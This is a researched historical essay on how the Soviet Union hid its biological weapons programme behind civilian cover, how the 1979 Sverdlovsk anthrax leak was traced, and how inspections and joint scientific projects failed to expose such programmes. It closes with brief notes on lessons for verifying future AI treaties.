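The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines, dietary supplements and protein. According to Zilinskas, this industry provided Biopreparat's "legend", or cover story. Another microbiology institute would not have looked unusual. Biopreparat also did a good deal of the work it claimed to do, which gave it a much better cover than an organisation that made only weapons would have had.

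If a provincial official saw through the first cover story and became curious about the local Biopreparat institute, staff would tell him that its work was secret because it was defensive. The country did have a secret programme of defence against biological attack, called Problem 5. The Ministry of Health's anti-plague institutes, which protected the country from dangerous diseases, had led it since the 1960s. The second story explained both the secrecy and the microbes, and the treaty allowed defensive work.

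Zilinskas finds it ironic that the Soviet government hid its lawful defensive work so thoroughly, but this secrecy probably helped to protect Ferment. If the defensive institutes had been open, the ones that stayed closed would have attracted attention.

The government also divided the programme into compartments. Scientists in Problem 5, except perhaps a few directors, knew nothing of Ferment. Access to the new programme required a special "F clearance", which very few officials had at the start. The programme was classified more highly than nuclear weapons, which, unlike biological weapons, were legal. Between 1990 and 1993, John Hines and colleagues interviewed senior Soviet planners and analysts for a two-volume study of Soviet strategy, and Zilinskas reports that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in it. Compartments weaken societal verification because people who do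 not know they are working on a weapon cannot report it.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, gave scientists in the secret laboratories who knew about the weapons work a justification for it. Every such scientist whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings at which KGB officers said that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this a crude appeal to patriotism, but it gave scientists with doubts a reason to think that breaking the treaty was fair. The KGB also watched the institutes. Two former anti-plague scientists say officers broke into a colleague's office safe in Rostov and took his handwritten notes on plague.

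Anti-plague scientists could publish some of their research, but Soviet publications never identified it as defensive. The Communist Party also had power over scientists' careers. Under Stalin, journal editors, institute directors, laboratory heads and even the librarians of scientific institutes needed a party committee's approval. Zilinskas says the system was largely the same under Brezhnev. Editors who owed their jobs to the Central Committee were unlikely to print a politically awkward paper.

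Travel was a weak point because the programme depended on Western genetics and benefited from people who knew Western scientists, but those people might defect while abroad. The first defector, the institute director Vladimir Pasechnik, walked into the British embassy in Paris in 1989 while visiting France.

The army relied on isolation where a cover story would not have been enough. From the 1950s it did all its realistic open-air testing on Vozrozhdeniye Island, far from any town. Its institute in Sverdlovsk, which leaked anthrax in 1979, stood inside a military compound.

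Soviet leaders also lied to the treaty's other members. Politburo papers prove that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme, yet he denied it to President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and Secretary of State James Baker. Leitenberg writes that between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme, without success. Gorbachev may not have known everything he was denying, because Soviet military officials habitually lied to him and to the Politburo. Moscow also spent decades accusing the United States of using biological weapons around the world, and Leitenberg calls all of these accusations fabrications.

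### Why a civilian cover was believable

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two properties of a technology to explain why civilian work hides some weapons better than others. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether both uses develop along the same path, how each is deployed, and how quickly one can be converted to the other. The second is integration, or how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

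Both properties affect the transparency-security trade-off. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors must see more before they can detect cheating, which raises *t*<sub>min</sub>. If the technology is widely used, inspectors are likely to learn about trade secrets or unrelated weapons, so the state can safely show them less and *t*<sub>max</sub> falls. Vaynman and Volpe call the area where both problems are severe a "dead zone" for arms control.

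They put biology in the dead zone from 1953, around the start of the revolution in molecular biology. Military use stayed confined to specialised units, but civilian use spread through many parts of the economy. A nuclear enrichment plant's purpose is hard to tell from outside, because it can produce both fuel for power stations and material for bombs. But the nuclear industry, unlike biology, is small and largely separate from everything else, and governments have let international inspectors into it without exposing much beyond it.

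Chemical weapons fit the theory less well. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology the same ratings as biology after 1953, with low distinguishability, little military integration and extensive civilian integration. Yet they place it outside the dead zone, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections. They attribute this to the narrow military role of chemical weapons, but biological weapons had a narrow role too. The technology made the BWC difficult to verify, but the treaty had no verification partly because negotiators chose to leave it out.

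The theory explains more convincingly why Biopreparat's disguise held up. A visitor to one of its institutes could have seen much the same equipment as in an ordinary microbiology laboratory, and staff who said they were developing a vaccine might have been telling the truth. Secrecy was also easier because biological weapons had a narrow military role, so few officers had to know about them.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems may be indistinguishable without access to their inner workings, and states will fear that such access would reveal too much about their other military and commercial systems. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, although violations would then be discovered only after the damage was done. If a joint project banned frontier training elsewhere, its inspectors would have to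 tell forbidden training runs from permitted commercial computing, but they would not need to know whether a secret system was military or civilian.

### Documents, witnesses and Ken Alibek

The evidence for this is uneven. The military officers who ran the programme have spoken about it only to deny that it existed or that it was offensive, and the official archives remain closed. The main exception is a set of Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, which surfaced in 2006. According to Leitenberg, they show Soviet leaders discussing the programme from November 1986 under the name "Special Problems", and considering a plan to destroy its stockpiles and keep the rest. President Boris Yeltsin also admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, though the Russian government now denies it again. The papers and the admission establish that the Soviet Union had an offensive programme and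 that its leaders knew, but not why an earlier group of leaders expanded it in 1971.

Most of what outsiders know about the inside of Biopreparat comes from people who worked there. The best known is Ken Alibek, described in the subtitle of his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) as the man who ran the programme. That claim needs some caution because, as Zilinskas points out, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions. He adds that Alibek and Igor Domaradskij, another Biopreparat scientist who wrote a memoir, would have had little information about the defensive programme because information was compartmentalised.

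The main story has support from sources other than Alibek. Pasechnik defected before him, and Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists. Zilinskas cites both Alibek's book and research by the historians Valentin Bojtzov and Erhard Geissler for the 1928 decree, which Alibek cannot have witnessed. For the role of Western genetics in the 1970s expansion, he relies on Alibek, Domaradskij and Anthony Rimmington, who has also written about the programme.

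But several witnesses can make the same mistake. Biopreparat scientists learned much of what they knew about the military side from talking to army colleagues, so two of them may be repeating the same rumour. Leitenberg found no evidence for the claim that the Soviet Union had intercontinental missiles with biological warheads.

### Why sign a treaty and then break it?

The treaty may have made cheating more attractive. It had no inspectors, so cheaters were unlikely to be caught, and countries that thought biological weapons were being abandoned had less reason to prepare for an attack. Zilinskas lists the good prospects for secrecy among six factors behind the Soviet decision.

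Secrecy also had a drawback, because a weapon that nobody knows about cannot deter anybody. This suggests that Soviet planners wanted the weapons for use in a war, although it is unclear against whom. Zilinskas thinks they had both the United States and China in mind. Leitenberg notes that the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and concludes that Europe and China must have been the targets. Their book says they could not settle the question.

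Some of the pressure for the programme came from scientists who wanted money. Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics in favour of the theories of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, and by 1970 Soviet biology was far behind the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted to catch up. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would give full support to one weapon, though Zilinskas acknowledges that the remark may be apocryphal. According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to use the new biology for weapons. Pasechnik never read it and knew of it only from friends at the Academy.

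Ovchinnikov's ally in the army was Smirnov. Domaradskij claimed that Smirnov's programme had been so unproductive in the late 1960s that commanders thought of ending it. If these accounts are right, the Soviet Union broke the treaty partly because a scientist wanted a budget and a general wanted to save his department. They did not have to persuade many people, since Brezhnev left most military decisions to the Ministry of Defence. Brezhnev may also have seen no contradiction between signing the treaty and continuing the programme. He reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that Moscow would go along with the capitalists for a time to get their credit and technology while continuing its large military programmes.

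American agencies may have given the Soviet Union more reason to cheat. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon ended the offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that it was continuing in secret. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of the operation only in early 1971, and it had stopped by the middle of that year.

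Leitenberg and Zilinskas at first thought that this deception "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), and the Federation of American Scientists quotes them calling it "a horrendous mistake". Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that it had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, foreign ministry officials and senior scientists. The Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but they date from at least fifteen years after the decision, so the omission is weak evidence that it had no effect. Both of Leitenberg's views could be correct if the false reports enlarged one part of a programme that Moscow would have expanded anyway.

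The false messages may have had some influence, because they arrived while Soviet leaders were still deciding. But Soviet suspicion began before the messages. Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, found a reference in an archive index to a secret decree of August 1967, though he could not obtain the decree itself. It called for Soviet preparations to match the American programme, which was real at the time. Soviet intelligence also seems never to have located a secret American weapons site between 1971 and 1992, yet the Soviet programme continued. The deception probably strengthened Ovchinnikov and Smirnov's case, but they also had other arguments.

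American openness did little to ease Soviet suspicions that the United States was still working on biological weapons. Reporters watched the United States destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former weapons laboratories that were about to become a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet officials suspected that Washington had moved the weapons work into universities and companies, much as their own government did with Biopreparat. In 1970 a US Army journal had published an article about "ethnic weapons". In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers probably read the American one the same way.

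The open sources that Leebaert expected Moscow to rely on were certainly available. Zilinskas is sure the heads of the KGB and of military intelligence had raw reports from which they could tell that the American programme had ended. But they may not have passed this on to the soldiers and civilian officials below them, and military intelligence had a record of exaggerating American strength to win money for new weapons.

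## How was the Soviet programme found out, and why did it take so long?

An anthrax outbreak in 1979 and satellite photographs of likely sites made Western governments suspect that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme, but they had no proof until a scientist from Biopreparat defected in 1989. Even then, they never persuaded Moscow to open the military laboratories at the centre of the programme.

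### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people began to fall ill with fever, coughs and trouble breathing in the southern districts of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. Those who died lived for an average of about three days after their first symptoms. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, later traced 66 deaths and 11 survivors. Soviet doctors reported 64 deaths and 32 survivors, so the team probably missed some people who recovered.

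Everyone in the district could see that something was wrong. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and clinics vaccinated about 47,000 of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Newspapers and posters warned against uninspected meat and sick animals, and officials at highway checkpoints burned meat coming in from the south. The military took little part and, according to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, did not reveal the nature of the outbreak even to the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known. Many of the people who spread the story about tainted meat may therefore have believed it.

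The official story was plausible because anthrax had infected livestock in the region since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle south of the city did die of it that spring. Soviet journals published this version in 1980. Soviet doctors later gave a fuller account, in which 79 people had caught anthrax in the gut from bad meat and 17 through the skin.

The KGB confiscated the hospital and public health records, but two pathologists who had performed autopsies during the epidemic, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, still had some preserved tissue and notes on 42 of the dead. They published their findings after the Soviet Union dissolved. Meselson (1993), in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*, reported their main conclusion, that the victims had inhaled the spores.

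The evidence survived, but it was scattered among people who had no independent court or newspaper to take it to. News of the outbreak leaked abroad in the autumn of 1979, and the Western press reported it early in 1980. In 1990, Russian newspapers finally began to quote local doctors who doubted the story about meat.

### Why some Western scientists believed the official account

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years trying to get independent scientists into Sverdlovsk. According to his *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986), in the summer of that year he asked the head of the Pugwash Conferences, an international scientists' organisation, to renew an earlier request to Soviet officials. The officials instead invited him to Moscow, where he met four physicians who had treated or investigated the victims. Two of the physicians toured the United States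 in 1988. Meselson and three of his later co-authors came away thinking the Soviet doctors had made a plausible case, but still wanted more evidence from autopsies and about where the victims had been.

They had some reason to distrust the American government's account. The Reagan administration had accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of spraying a toxin called yellow rain, and Meselson had helped to show that the samples were bee droppings full of pollen. The 1988 newsletter that carried Meselson's *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* also criticised American officials for making no real attempt to confront evidence that they were wrong. It called on the United States and the Soviet Union to open their biological defence laboratories to visiting scientists. But the yellow rain mistake was weak evidence about what had happened in Sverdlovsk.

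The Soviet doctors were also real clinicians describing real patients. Scientists in open countries normally give such accounts a lot of weight, because a doctor who misreports 64 deaths can expect a colleague to contradict him in print. But the KGB had taken the records of the colleagues who could have contradicted these doctors, and those colleagues had nowhere to publish.

### How the 1994 study found the source

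Meselson's team finally reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Without the hospital records, they had to work out who had died. They started from a list of 68 names that the Russian government had compiled from KGB records to compensate families. They checked the list against gravestones, the pathologists' notes and lists from hospitals, and interviewed relatives or friends of 43 of those listed. Re-examining preserved tissue ruled out anthrax in three cases, and the autopsy notes added one unidentified man, bringing the total to 66 deaths.

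The team then mapped where the patients had been in the first week of April. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77. Of these, 57 had spent their days in a narrow strip about four kilometres long that ran south from Compound 19, a military microbiology institute. Three more lived in the strip. The 57 included five reservists who lived and worked elsewhere but had attended daytime classes at the army base next to the institute. The classes began on Monday 2 April, and the first patient on the team's list fell ill on 4 April.

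Weather records gave the date as 2 April, when the wind blew along the strip, from the institute towards the victims, for most of the day. It rarely did so again that month. Livestock had died in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Evidence from livestock also helped to rule out the official story that meat had caused the epidemic. If it had, the animals should have fallen ill well before the people, and the victims should have been scattered across the places where the meat was sold. Soviet doctors said the livestock outbreak had begun in late March, but the earliest livestock deaths with a documented diagnosis were on 5 April, in the village of Abramovo. Owners there told the team that nobody in the village had caught anthrax.

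The team used the death rate to estimate how much anthrax had escaped. About 2 per cent of the workers at a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind had died. On one set of assumptions, drawn from experiments on monkeys and an American military estimate for humans, inhaling nine spores would kill 2 per cent of people. For each worker to inhale that many at that distance, the institute would have had to release about four billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. Other assumptions gave a figure 150 times larger, but still less than a gram.

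The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab* quoted Meselson calling the result "definitive proof". It was very good proof of where the anthrax came from, but it did not prove that the Soviet Union had broken the BWC. Officials at the institute said they had been developing a better vaccine, which the treaty allows, and a leak of a few milligrams could have come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons plant. Meselson and colleagues said they did not know what the institute had been doing or why the spores escaped.

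The wind readings came from an archive in Colorado, so outsiders could probably have looked them up much earlier. But they lacked the victims' names and addresses, which people in Sverdlovsk had known all along. The tissue was still useful decades later, when Medical Xpress (2016) reported that researchers had recovered the anthrax genome from it.

### What Western intelligence knew before 1989

*Russia Biological Overview*, by the American non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, lists six military sites that American and British intelligence had already identified as possible biological weapons facilities, including Compound 19. Inspectors later visited three of the others, at Berdsk, Omutninsk and Pokrov, and found signs of weapons work at all of them. In 1984 the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of maintaining an offensive programme.

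Accounts differ on how good this intelligence was. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later inspected Soviet sites, wrote in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002* that the two governments had an impressive catalogue of it by the mid-1980s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in passages quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, call American intelligence for the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value" and say it was only a little better for the 1980s. They relied on declassified reports and say that an unknown number of others remain secret, some of which Kelly probably saw. But even he thought that, until Pasechnik defected, the evidence was not credible and detailed enough to get the attention of senior politicians.

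Detection took so long partly because a satellite can photograph a large building with unusual ventilation, but not the culture inside a fermenter. The treaty also had no inspections. A member that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

Accidents did not reliably expose the programme either. In 1971 smallpox broke out in Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, reportedly after the army tested a smallpox weapon on Vozrozhdeniye Island. Soviet health authorities kept the outbreak secret, and according to NTI, Western intelligence does not seem to have noticed it. The outbreak in Sverdlovsk, a much larger city, killed too many people to be easily hidden.

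### What the two defectors added

Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He could say which institutes were working on weapons, what each one did and how large the whole programme was. Western governments learned that they had badly underestimated it. In mid-March 1990, according to Leitenberg, the United States and Britain jointly asked the Soviet government to end the programme.

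Ken Alibek, who left for the United States in 1992, had been Biopreparat's first deputy director and had seen more of the organisation than Pasechnik. He had accompanied the Soviet side during the first inspections, and he confirmed to the Americans that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors. He said Russia was still running parts of the programme. But outside experts have challenged his claim that the Red Army used tularemia, a bacterial disease, against German troops at Stalingrad, which was long before he joined the programme.

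Governments could check some of what the defectors told them. American and British officials chose the first four sites to inspect because Pasechnik knew them well, so the visits also tested his account, and it held up. The test was not fully independent, though. Kelly acknowledged that other intelligence sometimes influenced the technical judgements, which is hard to avoid when inspectors arrive with a witness's description and their hosts explain very little.

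### What the inspectors saw in January 1991

President Gorbachev invited the Americans and the British to visit Biopreparat in 1990, but the two sides took months to settle details such as how many people could come, how long they could stay and which buildings belonged to each site. Soviet officials used the time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the inspectors visited four institutes, at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad.

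At Obolensk the hosts kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers, citing quarantine. The two sides also argued over access to a chamber built for explosions, which a vaccine institute has little use for but which is a good place to test whether microbes survive a bursting bomb. At Koltsovo a technician admitted that the institute was working on smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted him, but could not explain why they had the virus there.

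Staff at Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt. Such mills matter because anthrax and other agents are most dangerous as a powder fine enough to reach the lungs.

The inspectors had seen enough to confirm what their governments believed, but Kelly admitted that they never found conclusive proof. They could not examine documents, and the hosts disputed their right to take samples. Each piece of equipment had a possible, if poor, civilian explanation, but Pasechnik's testimony made the equipment highly incriminating.

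Soviet officials then asked to see American sites, and in December 1991 they visited three old weapons sites and a company that made vaccines for the military. They found derelict bunkers and filling lines left over from before 1969 and claimed that the United States was preserving a dormant weapons programme. Kelly thought the claim was an obvious attempt to match the Western complaint. He also thought agreeing to return visits had been a mistake, or at least a damaging concession, because it shifted attention away from the Soviet violations.

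### The Trilateral Agreement

The Soviet Union dissolved that month. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and said that work had continued until March of that year, after Russia had taken over. He had been the Communist Party's chief official in the Sverdlovsk region when the outbreak occurred there in 1979. In May 1992 a Russian newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted military work caused it. The head of his own disarmament committee then said he doubted this.

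Yeltsin banned the programme by decree in April and promised to dismiss the officials who had run it, but he did not. More defectors arrived, and the American and British governments concluded that the work was still going on. In September the three governments signed a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement, to settle the matter.

Kelly and Leitenberg describe the statement differently. Leitenberg says Russia committed to opening the Ministry of Defence's facilities. Kelly says Russia agreed to visits to non-military sites at any time, and that talks soon centred on how to arrange visits to military ones. The accounts are compatible if the statement promised military visits in principle and left the terms for later, but Western officials never got those terms.

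Inspectors got a second round of visits to civilian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, when they went to Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and, for the second time, Obolensk. At the first three they found evidence of work since 1975 that was hard to explain as medicine or farming, including large production lines in buildings hardened against attack and space for machines to fill weapons. But the agreement allowed only four sites in each round, so the Russians had a strong interest in defining a site narrowly. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, they treated suspicious organisations on the same grounds as separate sites, which the inspectors could enter only by giving up a visit somewhere else.

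On the return visits to the United States, Russian inspectors asked to see two plants belonging to the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that it would not let them in until Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly did not think the visits had put those secrets at much risk, but the episode alarmed the whole American pharmaceutical industry. He believed it contributed to Washington's decision in July 2001 to reject a draft inspection protocol for the BWC, after six years of negotiations. A private company in an open society could also obstruct inspection, publicly and lawfully.

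The talks faded out after 1994. The Americans and the British gave confidential accounts of their own past programmes, and Russia replied with a presentation that fell well short of theirs. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for the failure of the talks. But the last document in the talks was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, which the US secretary of state never answered. The US had other business with Russia that was more likely to succeed, and Kelly thought these competing priorities made it hard to keep up the pressure.

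The civilian visits could not have shown whether the programme had ended, even if they had gone perfectly. The Ministry of Defence held the stockpiles and the main peacetime production plants, and it was Biopreparat's only customer for weapons. It could have continued the programme in its own laboratories even if every Biopreparat institute had switched to making vaccines. Inspectors at the civilian sites could not have distinguished this from a complete shutdown.

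Western donors later paid to convert many of the civilian institutes and gained enough access to be confident that the work there was legitimate. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to them. According to NTI, many of the officers who had run the Soviet programme took charge of Russia's biological defence work and of the commission that was supposed to oversee disarmament. Western governments by then knew a great deal about the programme, but they had no way to force these officers to open the laboratories, and Yeltsin showed little interest in trying.

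### Russian compliance and the verification talks now

Russia has made it a crime to reveal information about the old programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so someone like Pasechnik would now risk prosecution even for describing past work. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that nobody outside knew what the military laboratories had been doing since 1992, so Russia might still have parts of an offensive programme, or the situation might be better than people feared.

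The American government has been less cautious. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*, a State Department report issued after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 found that Russia, China and North Korea had all failed to meet their BWC commitments. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) continues this series and assesses the United States' own compliance as well as other countries'. Russia denies breaking the treaty. Because there are no international inspectors, other states have to decide whether to trust American intelligence about America's rivals.

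Russia now makes similar accusations. Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Russian defence ministry said newly released American documents backed its claim that US-funded laboratories in Ukraine had done military biological work. A Russian general pointed to a map of laboratories that had studied plague, anthrax and Ebola. Such studies are legal under the BWC and normal in public health, so the map is weak evidence of a weapons programme. Ukraine has denied the claim. The UN said in 2022 that it had no information about a violation, and the Security Council rejected a Russian proposal for an investigation that November.

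The 2026 Kommersant newspaper report *Россия не получила ответов от США и Украины по теме биолабораторий* quotes Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, complaining that neither the United States nor Ukraine has answered Moscow's questions about biolaboratories. The report adds that such an accusation does not automatically lead to an international inspection, because members would have to decide separately to start one.

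News of a recent death in Siberia got out faster than news of the Sverdlovsk outbreak had, but outside scientists still could not check the official account. In the autumn of 2026 Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old worker at the Irkutsk anti-plague institute, died of pneumonia. Young (2026), in *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague*, reported that officials had at first monitored nearly 200 of her contacts. The story reached the foreign press within about a week, and the World Health Organization asked Moscow for details. Russian officials said that tests had found no microbe connected with her work. But Callaway, in *Death in Siberia lab sparks plague fears*, reported that they had not explained the quarantine or published a genome sequence that would let outside scientists check this claim. Young people sometimes die of ordinary pneumonia, and these early reports did not establish that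 she had plague.

The BWC's members set up a working group in 2022 to discuss verification and other issues, but the treaty still has no inspectorate. In September 2025 the United States proposed an AI-based system for verifying compliance. Software might help analysts compare scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and perhaps notice an institute whose published work does not match its size. But in the Soviet case, analysts had suspected several of the right sites for years and still needed a witness or a sample from inside to show that a site was making weapons. Analysts using an AI system would need the same evidence.

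## Have states used joint scientific projects to feed secret programmes?

Scientists at Biopreparat, a Soviet organisation, depended on journals and a few trips abroad for foreign knowledge. A member of a joint project gets that knowledge much more easily, because its government can send people to work in a shared laboratory or campaign and use at home whatever they learn or collect. Several states have done something like this while running weapons programmes, but their partners sometimes knew about the weapons work, and the joint project was rarely the reason the weapons programmes succeeded.

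### A virus from India

In 1955 the governing assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) rejected a plan to eradicate smallpox as unrealistic. Three years later Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradication again, and in 1959 the WHO started a programme. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in May 1980 the WHO announced that the disease was gone.

The Soviet army was making smallpox weapons throughout this period. Alibek and Handelman (1999) say in *Biohazard* that the army opened its first smallpox weapons factory near Moscow in 1947, eleven years before Zhdanov's proposal. Zilinskas also includes smallpox among the weapons the Soviet Union developed before 1972 and calls it perhaps the most powerful of them.

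According to the memoir, a traveller from India brought smallpox to Moscow in 1959 and infected 46 people. Partly because of this, the Soviet government sent a medical team to India to help fight the disease, and KGB agents went with it. They brought back a strain that was highly virulent and stayed infectious for a long time in storage. Weapons scientists called it India-1967, after the year they isolated it, and within a few years it was the army's main strain.

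If this is true, the campaign gave the weapons programme both material and cover. Collecting samples from patients is a normal part of disease control, so people in India would have had little reason to object. But Alibek cannot have witnessed any of it, because he was about 17 in 1967 and joined Biopreparat in 1975. He also describes a team sent by Moscow, and it may not have worked under the WHO. His figures for the stockpile vary too. In his memoir, he writes that military commanders ordered an annual stock of twenty tons in the 1970s, while the Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* (2009) reports that he told the CIA about a stockpile of several tons.

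The strain improved a weapon that the Soviet Union had already had for about twenty years. Soviet doctors could have taken an Indian strain from the patients in Moscow instead. But a team in India could compare many strains and choose the best, which may explain why the KGB thought the trip worthwhile.

The Soviet programme probably gained more from the success of the eradication campaign than from the strain. Once smallpox was gone, countries stopped vaccinating against it, and the number of people without protection grew each year. Alibek and Handelman write that soon after the WHO announced eradication, Soviet planners put smallpox on the list of weapons to improve between 1981 and 1985. The WHO also restricted the remaining virus to four laboratories and later to two, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. This gave the Soviet Union a lawful reason to keep some smallpox, but only in Moscow,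 so the virus that inspectors heard about at Koltsovo in 1991 should not have been there.

There is less evidence about Zhdanov's own part in the weapons programme. Capital Research Center's *Deception & Misdirection* says that by 1973 he chaired a government council on molecular biology and genetics. His deputy, Igor Domaradskij, later described the council in a memoir as the "brains" of the biological weapons programme. The Center is a conservative American campaigning group and not an authority on Soviet biology, but Domaradskij was well placed to know what the council did.

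Even so, Zhdanov may have been sincere when he proposed eradicating smallpox in 1958. That was fifteen years before the date the Center gives for his chairmanship, and nothing in these accounts connects him with the trip to India. But his foreign colleagues would have found it very hard to tell a sincere proposal from one made with weapons research already in mind.

The WHO's own work revealed none of this. The outside world learned of the smallpox weapon from Alibek, twelve years after the campaign ended.

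### Chinese physicists at Dubna

In March 1956, eleven socialist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow, as their counterpart to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The institute grew out of a secret weapons programme. According to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, in *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, Soviet scientists heard about the plans for CERN at a conference in 1955 and persuaded their government to declassify one of its atomic project's sites, including the particle accelerators there. The first director had earlier supervised a laboratory in the Soviet bomb project. The Soviet Union paid 47 per cent of the budget, China paid 20 per cent, and the others paid between 1 and 7 per cent each.

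The best-known Chinese scientist at Dubna was Wang Ganchang, who arrived in 1956 and became a deputy director. He led the group that discovered a new antiparticle in 1959. JINR's *Remembering Founders* says that he returned to Beijing on 22 December 1960 and joined the atomic bomb project. China tested its first bomb in October 1964. JINR's *Recalling founders* (2021) describes Wang as one of the creators of China's atomic weapons.

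China gained trained scientists from Dubna. In *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)*, Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov (2021) conclude that the experience made Chinese scientists a new force in their country's nuclear industry and boosted its weapons work. The research at Dubna was on fundamental particles and had little direct use in designing a bomb. But a bomb project also needs physicists who can run large experiments and direct other scientists, and Wang Ganchang had done both.

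China would very probably have built the bomb without Dubna. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Zuoyue Wang, 2010) dates the Chinese leadership's decision to build it to 15 January 1955, more than a year before the institute existed. China also got more direct help from the Soviet government, which supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron and in October 1957 promised a prototype bomb. The Soviet government postponed delivery of the bomb in June 1959 and withdrew its advisers a year later. Beijing then moved Wang Ganchang and other senior physicists into the bomb project full time to replace the lost help.

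Western universities probably did more for the Chinese bomb than Dubna did. About 2,000 scientists returned to China from abroad between 1949 and 1956, most of them from the United States. One was Deng Jiaxian, who earned his doctorate at Purdue University in 1950 and became a chief designer of the bomb. Wang Ganchang himself had earned his doctorate in Berlin under the physicist Lise Meitner. During the Korean War the American government forbade some 5,000 Chinese students to go home, but many returned through a third country.

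The Soviet hosts knew about the Chinese programme. Mao had asked Khrushchev for help with a bomb in October 1954, and Khrushchev had tried to talk him out of it. But the Soviets did not foresee the end of the alliance. By the time Wang Ganchang went home, the two governments were quarrelling, and Chinese planners increasingly expected any war to be with the Soviet Union. China remained a member of the Dubna institute throughout its work on the bomb. According to a Chinese record in the archive of the Wilson Center (1965), it gave notice of its withdrawal only in June 1965, eight months after the test.

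Governments openly join scientific bodies to learn from other members. When the Soviet Union was about to join the international physicists' union in 1956, the head of the Central Committee's science department argued that such ties brought broad information about foreign scientific achievements. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov add that Moscow and Washington used their 1958 exchange agreement to gather intelligence. A host therefore can't identify a cheater by its wish to learn, because honest members want to learn too.

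### Iraq under inspection

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that inspectors measure the nuclear material a state has declared, check building layouts and install surveillance to make sure nobody diverts material to a weapon.

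The early inspection system concentrated on declared sites, and Baker reports that it repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The most serious failure was in Iraq, which came close to building a bomb despite the inspections. The agency learned how far Iraq had got only after the country's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors could go almost anywhere.

Membership gave Iraqi officials a chance to learn what inspectors looked for. Anyone who hosted the inspectors' regular visits could see that they counted the declared material and did not search other buildings. A clean inspection record may also have made other governments less suspicious. Both advantages helped with concealment. Membership did not give Iraq a bomb design or enriched uranium, and the enrichment work depended on Iraqi engineers and foreign equipment.

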